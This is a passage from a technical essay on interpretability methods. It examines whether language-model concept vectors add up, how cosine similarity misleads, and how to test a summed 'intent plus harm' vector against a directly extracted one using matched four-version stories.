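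Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.81 out of 1, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.38. A sum of fixed word vectors would be the same for both phrases in every pair. Transformers process words in order and could in principle do better, but most of the correlations fell to around zero. When the phrases were placed in full sentences, the highest correlation in any model was still below 0.3.

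A classifier trained to recognise paraphrases showed the same pattern. It was very accurate on ordinary pairs, where paraphrases tend to share more words than random pairs do. Yu and Ettinger then made every pair share exactly half its words, so that the classifier had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". Accuracy dropped to about 60% at best, with chance at 50%.

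Word overlap could mislead a test of intent to harm in the same way. Suppose the intent texts often contain "deliberately", the harm texts often contain "injured", and the texts for the direct vector contain both. The sum could then match the direct vector because the same two words contributed to each, even if the model did not represent malice. To rule this out, researchers could take the direct vector from stories that convey deliberate harm without using those words, such as one about someone loosening a rival's brakes.

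### Newer embedding models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, repeated the comparison with BERT and three newer embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, often for use in search. The main dataset had 8,956 compound words such as "bookstore" and "waterfall".

Nagar and colleagues tried six rules for predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its two words: plain addition, weighted addition, entry-by-entry multiplication, dilation (stretching one vector in the direction of the other), a small neural network, and ridge regression, which fits a linear map from both words to the compound. Ridge regression scored highest overall. The last column below shows how well the cosines for addition separate from those between random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0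 (no separation) to 1.

| Model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Separation from random pairs, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

Weighted addition and dilation gave almost the same results as plain addition. Multiplication failed, with cosines near zero in the newer models and −0.61 in BERT. The entries of these vectors, unlike word counts, can be negative, and multiplying two large negative entries gives a large positive one. BERT has the highest cosine for addition but the worst separation, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar.

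Averaged over the three newer models, addition reaches a cosine of 0.772 and ridge regression reaches 0.868. Nagar and colleagues call addition's result surprisingly good, and the two methods have almost equal separation scores. But ridge regression closes about 40% of the gap between addition's cosine and a perfect 1. In OpenAI's model, the sum is on average about 52 degrees from the compound's vector, far from an exact match.

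They also tried 625 combinations of common adjectives and nouns, including implausible ones such as "metal papaya", and addition worked well for these too. In these models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was closer to the vector for "red ball" than either word's vector was, so the match did not come from one word alone. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum was almost as close to "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was.

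The fit of addition also matches human judgement slightly better in the newer models than in the older ones. People rated how predictable each compound's meaning is, and these ratings correlated with the fit of addition at 0.22 to 0.28 in the newer models and −0.11 in BERT. In the newer models, compounds with less predictable meanings, like "bluetooth", therefore tend to lie further from the sum of their parts, but the tendency is weak.

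The vectors of invented compounds such as "zoodough" fit addition about as well as those of real ones. Nagar and colleagues conclude that additivity comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, but this doesn't follow, because all the models they tested were trained. A model that has never encountered "zoodough" has little information about it beyond "zoo" and "dough", so the compound's vector should resemble the sum of theirs. Isolating the effect of architecture would require running the same test on an untrained network.

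### Analogies and the part of the vector that adds

Analogies such as king − man + woman = queen test addition without needing a phrase. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that arithmetic on their word vectors could solve many of them. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) presented a broader test, on which GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, scored under 30%, compared with about 75% on the earlier questions. Accuracy also varies widely with the type of relation. One set of vectors scored 61% on one type and 9% on another, according to *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page from the Association for Computational Linguistics.

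Even the high scores partly reflect how researchers run the test. They usually look for the word nearest to king − man + woman but exclude the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, objects that a model can then score well simply by placing related words close together. The step from "man" to "woman" is often so short compared with the distances between words that the result is still nearest to "king". Once "king" is excluded, "queen" can be the answer just because it is the closest neighbour of "king", even if the step points in an unhelpful direction. Linzen therefore recommends comparing the scores with simple baselines. An obvious one is to answer with the nearest neighbour of "king", without any arithmetic.

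Some of the failures come from relying on a single pair of words. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" includes gender, but also whatever is peculiar to those two words. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd et al., 2016) found that averaging over several pairs improved accuracy. A difference in means over many texts has the same advantage.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, identified another source of error in Llama-2-7b. The model's activation for "Athens" represents the city along with much else, such as the word's spelling. The spelling of "Beijing" doesn't follow from the spellings of "Athens", "Greece" and "China", so even if the meanings add, leftover spelling information can push the result toward the wrong word.

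To separate the two, Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A head multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix V, which compresses it to far fewer dimensions, and then by a matrix O, which expands it back to full size. When the head attends fully to that token, it adds the product OVx to the residual stream. The matrix OV therefore picks out the part of x that the head transmits and discards the rest.

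They had previously identified two kinds of attention head that copy earlier text. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. The concept lens, L, is the sum of the OV matrices of the top 80 concept induction heads. The token lens is the same sum for the top 80 token induction heads.

For the capitals test, they put "She travelled to" before each name, so that the model would process it as a place, and recorded the activation at the name's last token. They multiplied each activation by L, computed

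L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China,

and checked whether L·Beijing was the nearest vector among all the words in the task. With the raw activations, accuracy was 47%. The concept lens raised it to 80%, about as accurate as the model itself when given five examples in a prompt. For changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding", Feucht and colleagues report that the token lens raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80%. Using the sum of all the heads' matrices was less effective on most tasks, so the improvement depends on choosing the right heads.

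Feucht and colleagues evidently allowed the words in the question as answers, since wrong answers were often one of those words. This makes their test stricter than the older ones, but it is also easier because the candidates were only the words in the task, not the model's whole vocabulary.

The lens can't create exact addition, except by discarding the error. Because L is a matrix,

L·a − L·b + L·b′ − L·a′ = L·(a − b + b′ − a′),

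where a and b are Athens and Greece, and a′ and b′ are Beijing and China. The bracket on the right is the interaction vector for the four words, up to sign. If it is zero, it stays zero, as under any linear map. If it isn't, the lens keeps only the part that the chosen heads transmit. So the result suggests that meanings nearly add in one part of the activation while the activation as a whole does not. That part seems to be fairly small, since accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions.

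The lens did not help with every relation. No single vector can represent "opposite", for instance, because it would have to turn "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" back into "possible", which only a vector of zero length could do. Relations that link many items to one answer, such as words to their first letters, also tended to fail.

A lens of this kind might bring the sum of the intent and harm vectors closer to the malice vector by removing information about wording. But it could also hide a real interaction between intent and harm. If the model represented malice along a separate axis that the chosen heads don't transmit, the sum would match the direct vector after the lens is applied, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that malice is just intent plus harm.

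### Red cars, fake guns and gravy trains

Addition suits phrases like "red car" best. A red car is both red and a car, and its colour has little effect on its other properties, so adding one vector for "red" can have roughly the right effect for cars, balls and chairs. Even "red" varies somewhat with the noun, since a red watermelon is red on the inside and a red traffic light is one whose red lamp is lit.

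"Fake gun" is harder because, as Baroni and Zamparelli note, a fake gun is not a gun. "Fake" cancels part of the noun's meaning, and which part depends on the noun. A fake gun can't shoot, while a fake passport doesn't entitle anyone to cross a border. Adding one fixed vector can't remove the right property in both cases, although multiplying by a matrix might.

Idioms are even harder. Liu and Neubig's annotators rated "gravy train", meaning an easy source of money, among the least compositional phrases. Nobody could work out its meaning from "gravy" and "train", so a model has to learn it separately because no general rule for combining the two words will produce it.

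Deliberate harm resembles "red car", since it is harm that is also deliberate. Intent to harm is closer to "fake gun", because it doesn't require any harm to occur. If Ana throws water at Ben believing it is boiling, but it is actually cool, she intended harm but caused none. A sum that includes the whole harm vector would describe this event badly. In the two-by-two grid, every story in the m11 cell contains actual harm, so the direct vector there represents deliberate harm and leaves out failed attempts.

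The percentages and cosines from phrases don't transfer to concepts like these, which could add up better or worse. Phrase studies usually add the complete vectors of individual words, which include information about spelling and whatever all vectors in the model have in common. Taking a difference in means cancels most of that, which should help addition. But the phrase "red car" contains the word "red", so its vector can match the sum just by preserving information about that word. A story can convey intent without any word for it, for instance by saying that Ana waited until Ben had turned his back. The model then has to infer the intent from the whole situation, and phrase studies provide little evidence about whether inferred concepts add in the same way.

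## What can the cosine between the sum and the direct vector show?

Researchers usually compare the sum and the direct vector by cosine similarity, as most of the phrase studies did. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. However, it can be high when addition fails and low when addition holds. To interpret it, researchers need to know how long the vectors are, how similar other concept vectors in the same model are, and how much sampling noise the vectors contain. The cosine also depends on the coordinates used.

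### What a cosine of 0.87 leaves out

Suppose activations have only three entries, and the averages in the two-by-two grid are m00 = (0, 0, 0) for neither concept, m10 = (2, 0, 0) for intent, m01 = (0, 3, 0) for harm and m11 = (2, 3, 2) for both. The sum is (2, 3, 0), the direct vector is (2, 3, 2), and the interaction vector is (0, 0, 2). The cosine between the sum and the direct vector is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, 13 / (√13 × √17), or about 0.87.

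| Vector | Entries | Cosine with the direct vector | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 3, 0) | 0.87 | 76% |
| Harm alone | (0, 3, 0) | 0.73 | 53% |
| Intent alone | (2, 0, 0) | 0.49 | 24% |
| Interaction | (0, 0, 2) | 0.49 | 24% |

The squared cosine is easier to interpret than the cosine. It is the share of the direct vector's squared length that the sum captures when scaled to come as close as possible to the direct vector. Here the cosine is 0.87, so the share is 76%. The sum already has the best length, so the interaction vector accounts for the remaining 24%. Harm alone captures 53%, which is more than two thirds of what the sum captures.

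The missing part is the only part specific to the combination, like the malice axis in the earlier example. It has little effect on the cosine because it is short, regardless of how useful it would be to a monitor.

The cosine also ignores any error in the sum's length. If m11 were (4, 6, 0), the direct vector would be exactly twice the sum and the cosine would be 1. The interaction vector would be (2, 3, 0), which holds 25% of the direct vector's squared length, about as much as in the first example. Researchers can catch this by also reporting r, the length of the sum divided by the length of the direct vector. The interaction's share is then

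1 + r² − 2r × cosine.

With r = 0.5 and a cosine of 1, this gives 0.25.

### When a high cosine is misleading

A sum is always fairly close to its larger components. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum. Suppose the model represents intent in harmless stories but not in harmful ones, so that m11 is (0, 3, 0). The direct vector for deliberate harm is then only the harm vector, but the sum still has a cosine of 0.83 with it. That is only slightly below the 0.87 in the original example, where the direct vector contains both components in full.

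Anything that all the vectors have in common raises the cosine further. Suppose that three unrelated concept vectors each consist of a shared part and a private part, and that all these parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other. Any two of the vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. Adding the first two doubles the shared part but not the private parts, which point in different directions, so the sum has a cosine of 0.58 with the third vector. The sum is therefore closer to the unrelated third concept than either of its components is. For the same reason, showing that "red" plus "ball" is closer to "red ball" than either word alone isn't enough to show that the concept vectors add up.

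Raw activations have a very large shared part, in newer models as well as the older ones from the phrase studies. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of activations, depending on the model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.90 even between activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer before making any comparisons.

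Structure shared across concept vectors can affect their cosines far more than whether the concepts match. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares vectors taken from audio with vectors taken from text for the same set of labels, such as emotions and animals. Some labels had higher cosines than others regardless of what they were compared with, and this accounted for 88% to 100% of the variation in the cosines. Whether the two labels matched accounted for at most 9.7%.

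A difference in means removes whatever all the texts have in common, but a badly chosen baseline can put a shared part back into the vectors. Suppose the baseline stories, the harmless accidents, come from newspaper reports and the stories in the other three cells from novels. The intent, harm and direct vectors then all contain the difference between novels and newspapers. If this difference has length 5 along a fourth axis, the sum becomes (2, 3, 0, 10) and the direct vector becomes (2, 3, 2, 5). The cosine rises from 0.87 to 0.91, although addition is now much less accurate. The interaction vector grows from length 2 to length 5.4 because the sum counts the genre difference twice and the direct vector counts it once.

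Even noise can produce a high cosine this way, because the intent, harm and direct vectors all use the same m00 and so share its sampling error. If the model represented neither concept, and the four averages differed only by independent errors of equal size, the sum would have an expected cosine of about 0.58 with the direct vector. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the harmless accidents for the component vectors and the other half for the direct vector.

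### Random vectors are the wrong comparison

Researchers often judge whether a cosine is high by comparing it with the cosines between random vectors. In a space of d dimensions, these cosines average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), for example, counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. In a model with 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.014, so any cosine above 0.027 would pass.

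Real concept vectors are much less evenly spread than random ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted 500 of them from Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 5,376 dimensions. For each word, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over 100 unrelated words. The cosines between pairs of these vectors averaged 0.03, but their standard deviation was 0.28, about twenty times what random vectors would give. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about half of all pairs would pass the random-vector test.

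Random vectors would give a standard deviation of 0.28 if they had only about 13 dimensions. The concept vectors span more than 13 dimensions, but they concentrate in a few directions. One direction accounted for 18.4% of the variance in the 500 vectors, whereas the largest share for 500 random vectors of the same size would be well under 1%.

A better comparison uses the direct vectors of other concepts, especially similar ones. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) does this for emotions in a speech model. The researchers extracted each emotion's vector from recordings of five speakers and compared it with the vectors from five other speakers. Across the two groups, the anger vector had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with the surprise vector. A cosine of 0.60 would be very high for random vectors, but here it is only 0.05 below anger's cosine with itself. Sadness was much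 more distinctive, as its cosine with its nearest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself.

When the researchers used all ten speakers for every emotion, the emotion vectors looked more alike, and about a third of their apparent similarity came from the speakers' voices. In a test of intent to harm, details that recur across the stories could also make the vectors look more alike, as shared words can.

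For intent to harm, useful neighbours might include deliberate help, negligence and anger. If the sum of the intent and harm vectors is as close to the anger vector as to the vector for intent to harm, a high cosine between the sum and the intent-to-harm vector is only weak evidence of addition.

### Sampling noise and the noise ceiling

The cosine can also be too low, most simply because the vectors are estimates. Two sets of stories about the same concept give slightly different averages, and in thousands of dimensions small errors add up to a large angle. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for a difference in means computed from n texts on each side. If we split the texts into halves and compute the vector from each half, the expected cosine between the two is approximately

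1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here d is the number of dimensions. The separation ρ is the distance between the two true means divided by the standard deviation of the activations in a single dimension.

Varshney measured this for harmful requests against harmless instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 1,536 dimensions. With 256 texts on each side, the separation ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers, and the agreement between halves ranged from 0.978 to 0.994. Agreement is much lower for less distinct concepts. In Varshney's simulations with 512 texts on each side and 4,096 dimensions, the expected agreement was 0.97 at a separation of 30, 0.76 at 10 and 0.22 at 3.

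The separation for intent may be small, because the deliberate and accidental versions of a story can differ in only a few words. But if every story appears in both versions, much of the variation between stories cancels in the subtraction. Varshney's formula would then overstate the noise, because it assumes the texts are independent.

One can correct the cosine between a sum and a direct vector for noise in three steps.

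1. **Measure the agreement between halves.** Suppose that the sums from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.67, and the direct vectors from the two halves have a cosine of 0.82.
2. **Adjust for the smaller samples.** Each half contains only half of the texts, so the full-sample vectors are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations, turns an agreement r into 2r / (1 + r). This gives 0.80 for the sum and 0.90 for the direct vector.
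3. **Divide by the noise ceiling.** The ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.85. If the observed cosine is 0.74, the corrected cosine is 0.74 / 0.85, or 0.87.

Without the correction, a researcher would square 0.74 and conclude that the sum misses 45% of the direct vector, when it really misses 24%.

The reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 come from an example in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which uses this ceiling to compare geometric patterns between models. The paper recommends always reporting the uncorrected value too, because dividing by a low ceiling amplifies any remaining error. A corrected value above 1 suggests that one of the correction's assumptions is wrong, such as the assumption that the errors in the two vectors are independent. They aren't independent if both vectors use the same m00.

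Noise also makes vectors longer on average, because random errors in thousands of dimensions rarely cancel. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts on each side, Varshney's uncorrected estimate of the separation was 5.0 when the true value was 3.0, and 4.0 when the true value was 0.5. The interaction vector combines errors from four averages instead of two, so with 256 texts in each cell, an interaction of zero would appear to have a length of about 5.7 on this scale. Researchers therefore need to subtract the expected contribution of noise from the interaction vector's squared length before they conclude that addition fails.

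### Vectors from different layers

A sum and a direct vector can also have a low cosine because they come from different layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, extracted vectors for 17 concepts, including deception and threat severity, from every layer of 29 models. Henry divided each model's layers into segments, one around each peak in how well the vector separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The vectors from the first and last layers of a segment had an average cosine of only 0.285. The direction sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring layers, with the largest change corresponding to an average cosine of about 0.62.

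Sampling noise explains little of this, at least in most models. Vectors from two halves of the same data had an average cosine of 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in gemma-2-2b. However, Henry measured this agreement at the layer where the concept was clearest, and estimates from the first layer of a segment are probably noisier. The figure of 0.285 also depends on how one divides the layers, since a concept can rotate more over a longer segment.

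If intent and harm added exactly at every layer, and the vector for intent to harm rotated as much as Henry's concepts did, a sum from the start of a segment would have a cosine of roughly 0.3 with the direct vector from the segment's end. The low cosine would reflect a difference in how the two layers represent the same concept, not a failure of addition. Yao and colleagues point out that although the residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, a direction at one layer is not necessarily equivalent to the same list of numbers at another. Researchers need a map between layers to compare their vectors.

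### Several good vectors for one concept

Even at a single layer, a concept may not have a unique direct vector. Suppose deliberate harm moves activations by 5 along each of two perpendicular axes, and activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each. A detector that uses only the first axis would be right about 99% of the time, and so would one that uses only the second. The difference in means points halfway between the two axes, at a cosine of 0.71 with each.

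Real models also have multiple good detectors for the same concept, such as two for harmful intent that lie 73 degrees apart. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that good detection directions fill a subspace, so no single direction is the detector for a concept. For both hallucination and output format, the cosine between a detector trained on data and the direction used for steering was close to 0.02, about what chance would give.

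Steering vectors vary in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically distinct vectors could produce indistinguishable behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) extracted vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly on average.

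A low cosine therefore doesn't show that the sum would be a poor detector or steering vector. The noise ceiling can also be too high. Two halves of the same dataset share a writing style, so their agreement doesn't show how much a new style would change the vector. If direct vectors from two sets of stories by different authors have a cosine of only 0.6, we can't expect the sum to have a cosine of 0.9 with either of them.

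### The cosine depends on the coordinates

As explained earlier, stretching or rotating the activation space cannot create or remove exact addition. Rotating the space or rescaling it uniformly also preserves all cosines, but stretching one axis more than another generally changes some of them. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, they become (10, 1) and (10, 0), and the cosine rises to 0.995.

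In the worked example, the sum (2, 3, 0) and the direct vector (2, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.87. Stretching the third axis tenfold lowers the cosine to 0.18, and shrinking it to a tenth raises the cosine to 0.998. The activations contain the same information in all three cases.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosines can be arbitrary in some simple linear models. These models are of the kind used to recommend films, and they predict a user's rating from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For some training objectives, stretching the user vectors and undoing the stretch in the item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged, as with a language model's context and output vectors. But it changes the cosine between two items, so that cosine depends on which of many equivalent solutions the training happened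 to find.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) objects that the problem comes from training that leaves the angles unconstrained, and that requiring every vector to have length one removes it. This is a fair defence for models trained with that constraint. But language models are trained to predict tokens, which does not directly require the angle between two concept vectors to be meaningful.

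How much the problem affects transformers depends on where researchers record the activations. Attention compares two kinds of vector, called queries and keys, by their dot product. Yao and colleagues note that stretching all the keys and shrinking the queries to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged, so cosines between keys do not describe what the model computes. This particular rescaling does not affect the residual stream, where most concept vectors come from. A cosine there does describe the trained model, but Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether it is stable across training runs before generalizing from it.

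### Whitening, dominant dimensions and centring

One way to choose the coordinates is to whiten the activations, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. If ordinary activations in the example had a standard deviation of 1 on the first two axes and 0.1 on the third, whitening would stretch the third axis tenfold and lower the cosine to 0.18. The whitened cosine may be more informative for a monitor, because a small movement is easy to detect along an axis where activations normally vary little. The original cosine may be more relevant for steering, because it reflects how far each vector actually moves the activations.

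Whitening also has drawbacks. It magnifies errors along directions with little variance, where a small mistake in the estimated variance has a large effect. Whitening alone can also make vectors nearly perpendicular, which complicates the dispute over hierarchical concepts such as animal and dog.

Without whitening, a few dimensions with very large values can determine the cosine. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes such dimensions in speech models. Suppose the worked example had a fourth axis like this, where intent and harm each move the activations by 10 and together move them by 20. The sum would be (2, 3, 0, 20) and the direct vector (2, 3, 2, 20), with a cosine of 0.995. The interaction vector would still be (0, 0, 2, 0), but its share of the direct vector's squared length would fall from 24% to 1%.

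Subtracting an average from every activation, called centring, can remove a part that the activations share. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, estimated this shared part by averaging the activations for 100 assorted words, and subtracted it before comparing concepts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared the cosines among output vectors in different model families, and found that subtracting each model's average output vector raised the agreement between families from 0.498 to 0.885.

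Subtracting a common average from every cell, however, doesn't change the vectors in the two-by-two grid, because the average cancels in differences such as m10 − m00. Replacing m00 with that average does change them, and is a mistake. If we measure every cell in the worked example from the mean of all four, the intent vector becomes (1, −1.5, −0.5) and the harm vector becomes (−1, 1.5, −0.5). Their sum is (0, 0, −1), and its cosine with the new direct vector, (1, 1.5, 1.5), is −0.64, compared with 0.87 when we measured the same cells from m00.

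## How should a composed vector be tested against a directly extracted one?

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with the cosine by choosing their texts carefully and measuring more than the angle between two vectors. The protocol below tests intent to harm, but it would work for any two concepts that can vary independently. It requires a model with open weights, because researchers have to record activations and, for the last test, change them.

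### Four versions of every story

Every storyline should appear in all four cells of the grid, with as little change in wording as possible.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | Accidental kindness (m00): Mara was unaware that the jar held fine honey. She stirred a spoonful into Tom's tea, and he drank it. | Accidental poisoning (m01): Mara was unaware that the jar held rat poison. She stirred a spoonful into Tom's tea, and he drank it. |
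| **On purpose** | Planned gift (m10): Mara was aware that the jar held fine honey. She stirred a spoonful into Tom's tea, and he drank it. | Deliberate poisoning (m11): Mara was aware that the jar held rat poison. She stirred a spoonful into Tom's tea, and he drank it. |

The four versions are almost the same length and end with the same sentence, so researchers can record activations at the final full stop of each. To limit the effect of shared words, other storylines should convey intent without "aware" and "unaware", for example through what Mara did the day before. Some should also separate aiming at a result from knowing it will happen, as when a surgeon knows that an incision will hurt later but doesn't make it to cause pain.

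The harmless cells need the same care. Honey is a treat, so the harm vector here runs from pleasant to harmful rather than from neutral to harmful, and a planned gift may involve generosity that an accidental kindness lacks. The interaction vector would then contain malice minus generosity. Replacing the honey with something neutral in half the storylines would show how much this matters.

Psychologists have already written stories of this kind to study moral judgement. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* uses 64 stories that vary intention and outcome independently. The harm is always a physical injury caused by an action, the agent never benefits from it, and the agent and victim have the same gender and equally common names. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* builds each story from fixed segments (background, a hint of what will happen, the agent's belief,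 the outcome), so it is easy to change the agent's belief without changing the outcome.

In these stories, however, the intention is already to harm. In an example from *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Grace puts a white substance into her friend's coffee. In some versions she believes it is sugar and in others poison, and she may be wrong. If she believes it is poison but it is sugar, she has tried to poison her friend and failed. The vector from the innocent version to this one is therefore a directly extracted vector for intent to harm, so researchers can't use it as the intent component. Failed attempts are still valuable for evaluation.

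### Keeping the texts apart

Researchers should divide the storylines into three groups, one for extracting the component vectors, one for extracting the direct vector and one for evaluation. All four versions of a storyline should go in the same group. Otherwise the sum and the direct vector could match partly because both encode details of the same storyline, such as Tom's tea.

Judging by Braun's results, a few hundred storylines per group is a sensible minimum, and a subtle concept may need more. For most of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a vector from 150 pairs of prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs. But the 500 pairs included the 150, so the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.55 even if they contained only noise. If the errors in different pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.95 in this design corresponds to only about 0.86 between vectors from two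 separate sets of 150.

The layer, token position, prompt format and extraction method should be the same for every vector. When Braun changed only the prompt format, the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

The extraction method can matter just as much. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square", in models that process images and text. The researchers used these vectors to make a model report an object that wasn't in the picture. Vectors made from average activations succeeded 78.1% of the time in a Qwen model and 75.3% in a Gemma model, while vectors from linear probes never succeeded in either. The paper suggests from this that the models bind colour to shape additively. But each vector came directly from pictures of the combination, so the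 experiment did not test whether adding the vectors for "red" and "square" gives the vector for "red square".

Researchers should also choose the layer before they compute the cosine between the summed vector and the directly extracted one, because picking the layer with the highest cosine would bias the test in favour of addition. They could, for instance, use the layer where the component vectors best separate a few storylines set aside for this purpose.

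### The contrast decides the answer

Suppose addition is exact, with no interaction between an intent vector of (2, 0, 0) and a harm vector of (0, 3, 0). Their sum is (2, 3, 0). To get the direct vector, a researcher averages the activations for deliberate poisonings and subtracts the average for a set of negative examples. The cosine between the sum and the direct vector depends on which negative examples are used.

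| Negative examples | Direct vector | Cosine with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental kindnesses | (2, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
| Planned gifts | (0, 3, 0) | 0.83 |
| Accidental poisonings | (2, 0, 0) | 0.55 |
| Equal mix of all three | (1.33, 2, 0) | 1.00 |

Using accidental poisonings as the contrast gives only the intent vector when addition is exact, so addition predicts a cosine of 0.55 between the direct vector and the sum. A researcher might still choose this contrast because a monitor for intent to harm has to tell malice from accident. If it is the only contrast available, the researcher should compare the direct vector with the intent vector instead of the sum.

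More generally, suppose that a share a of the negative examples are accidental harms, a share b are harmless deliberate acts, and the rest are harmless accidents. The direct vector is then

(1 − b) × intent vector + (1 − a) × harm vector + interaction vector.

An equal mix shortens both components by a third, which doesn't change the direction of their sum, but leaves the interaction vector at full length. If the interaction vector is (0, 0, 2), as in the earlier worked example, the cosine falls from 0.87 to 0.77 just because of the mix. Using only harmless accidents as negative examples avoids both problems.

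### Is the sum better than its parts?

Researchers can compute the cosine between the sum and the direct vector and correct it for the noise ceiling. They should do the same for the intent vector alone and the harm vector alone, because the sum has to be closer to the direct vector than either one is. In the worked example, adding the intent vector raised the cosine from 0.73 to 0.87.

Each of these cosines needs its own noise ceiling. In the earlier noise example, the sum had a reliability of 0.80 and an uncorrected cosine of 0.74. If the harm vector had a reliability of 0.90, its uncorrected cosine would be 0.66. The gain from adding intent would then look like 0.08, when it is really 0.14.

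Nagar and colleagues compared "red ball" with paraphrases and with an unrelated phrase, "color of door is green". Similar comparisons could give realistic upper and lower limits for the cosine between a composed vector and a direct one. For intent to harm, the upper limit could be the cosine between two direct vectors based on different authors' stories. The lower limit could be the cosine between the sum and the direct vector for an unrelated combination, such as an accidental rescue.

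Researchers can then test whether a weighted sum fits better than a plain one by finding the numbers α and β that bring α × intent + β × harm closest to the direct vector. Under exact addition, both are 1. If the direct vector were (1, 3, 0), α would be 0.5 and β would be 1, meaning that intent moves the activations only half as far in harmful stories as in harmless ones. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) allows any positive weights in its definition, so this case would still count as compositional. It fails the stricter test of exact addition because the interaction vector, (−1, 0, 0), is not zero.

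Noise makes fitted weights too small. If the intent and harm vectors are perpendicular and the intent vector has a reliability of 0.8, its fitted weight will be about 0.8 even when the true weight is 1. With two independent estimates of the intent vector, intent₁ and intent₂, a researcher can use

α = (intent₁ · direct) / (intent₁ · intent₂),

provided that the direct vector comes from a third set of storylines. The errors are then independent, so on average they cancel in both dot products.

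Fitting the weights also requires the direct vector, so researchers can't use this method to build a detector without examples of the combination. A fairer test would fit the weights on other pairs of concepts, such as intent and theft or intent and rescue, then apply them to intent and harm.

### Ranking the right pair against wrong ones

A high cosine between a summed vector and the direct vector for the same combination is more convincing if the sum is closer to that vector than to the direct vectors for other combinations. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide the closest published template in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 requests to digital assistants, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as a location or the name of a theatre, and averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of labels.

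They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for every concept to the remaining 89 averages, and added up the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination to predict its average. To measure chance performance, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The next table gives the cosine between predicted and actual averages, and how often the correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction.

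| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled labels | In the top five | In the top five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine but the smallest gap between real and shuffled labels, and it also identifies the correct combination least often.

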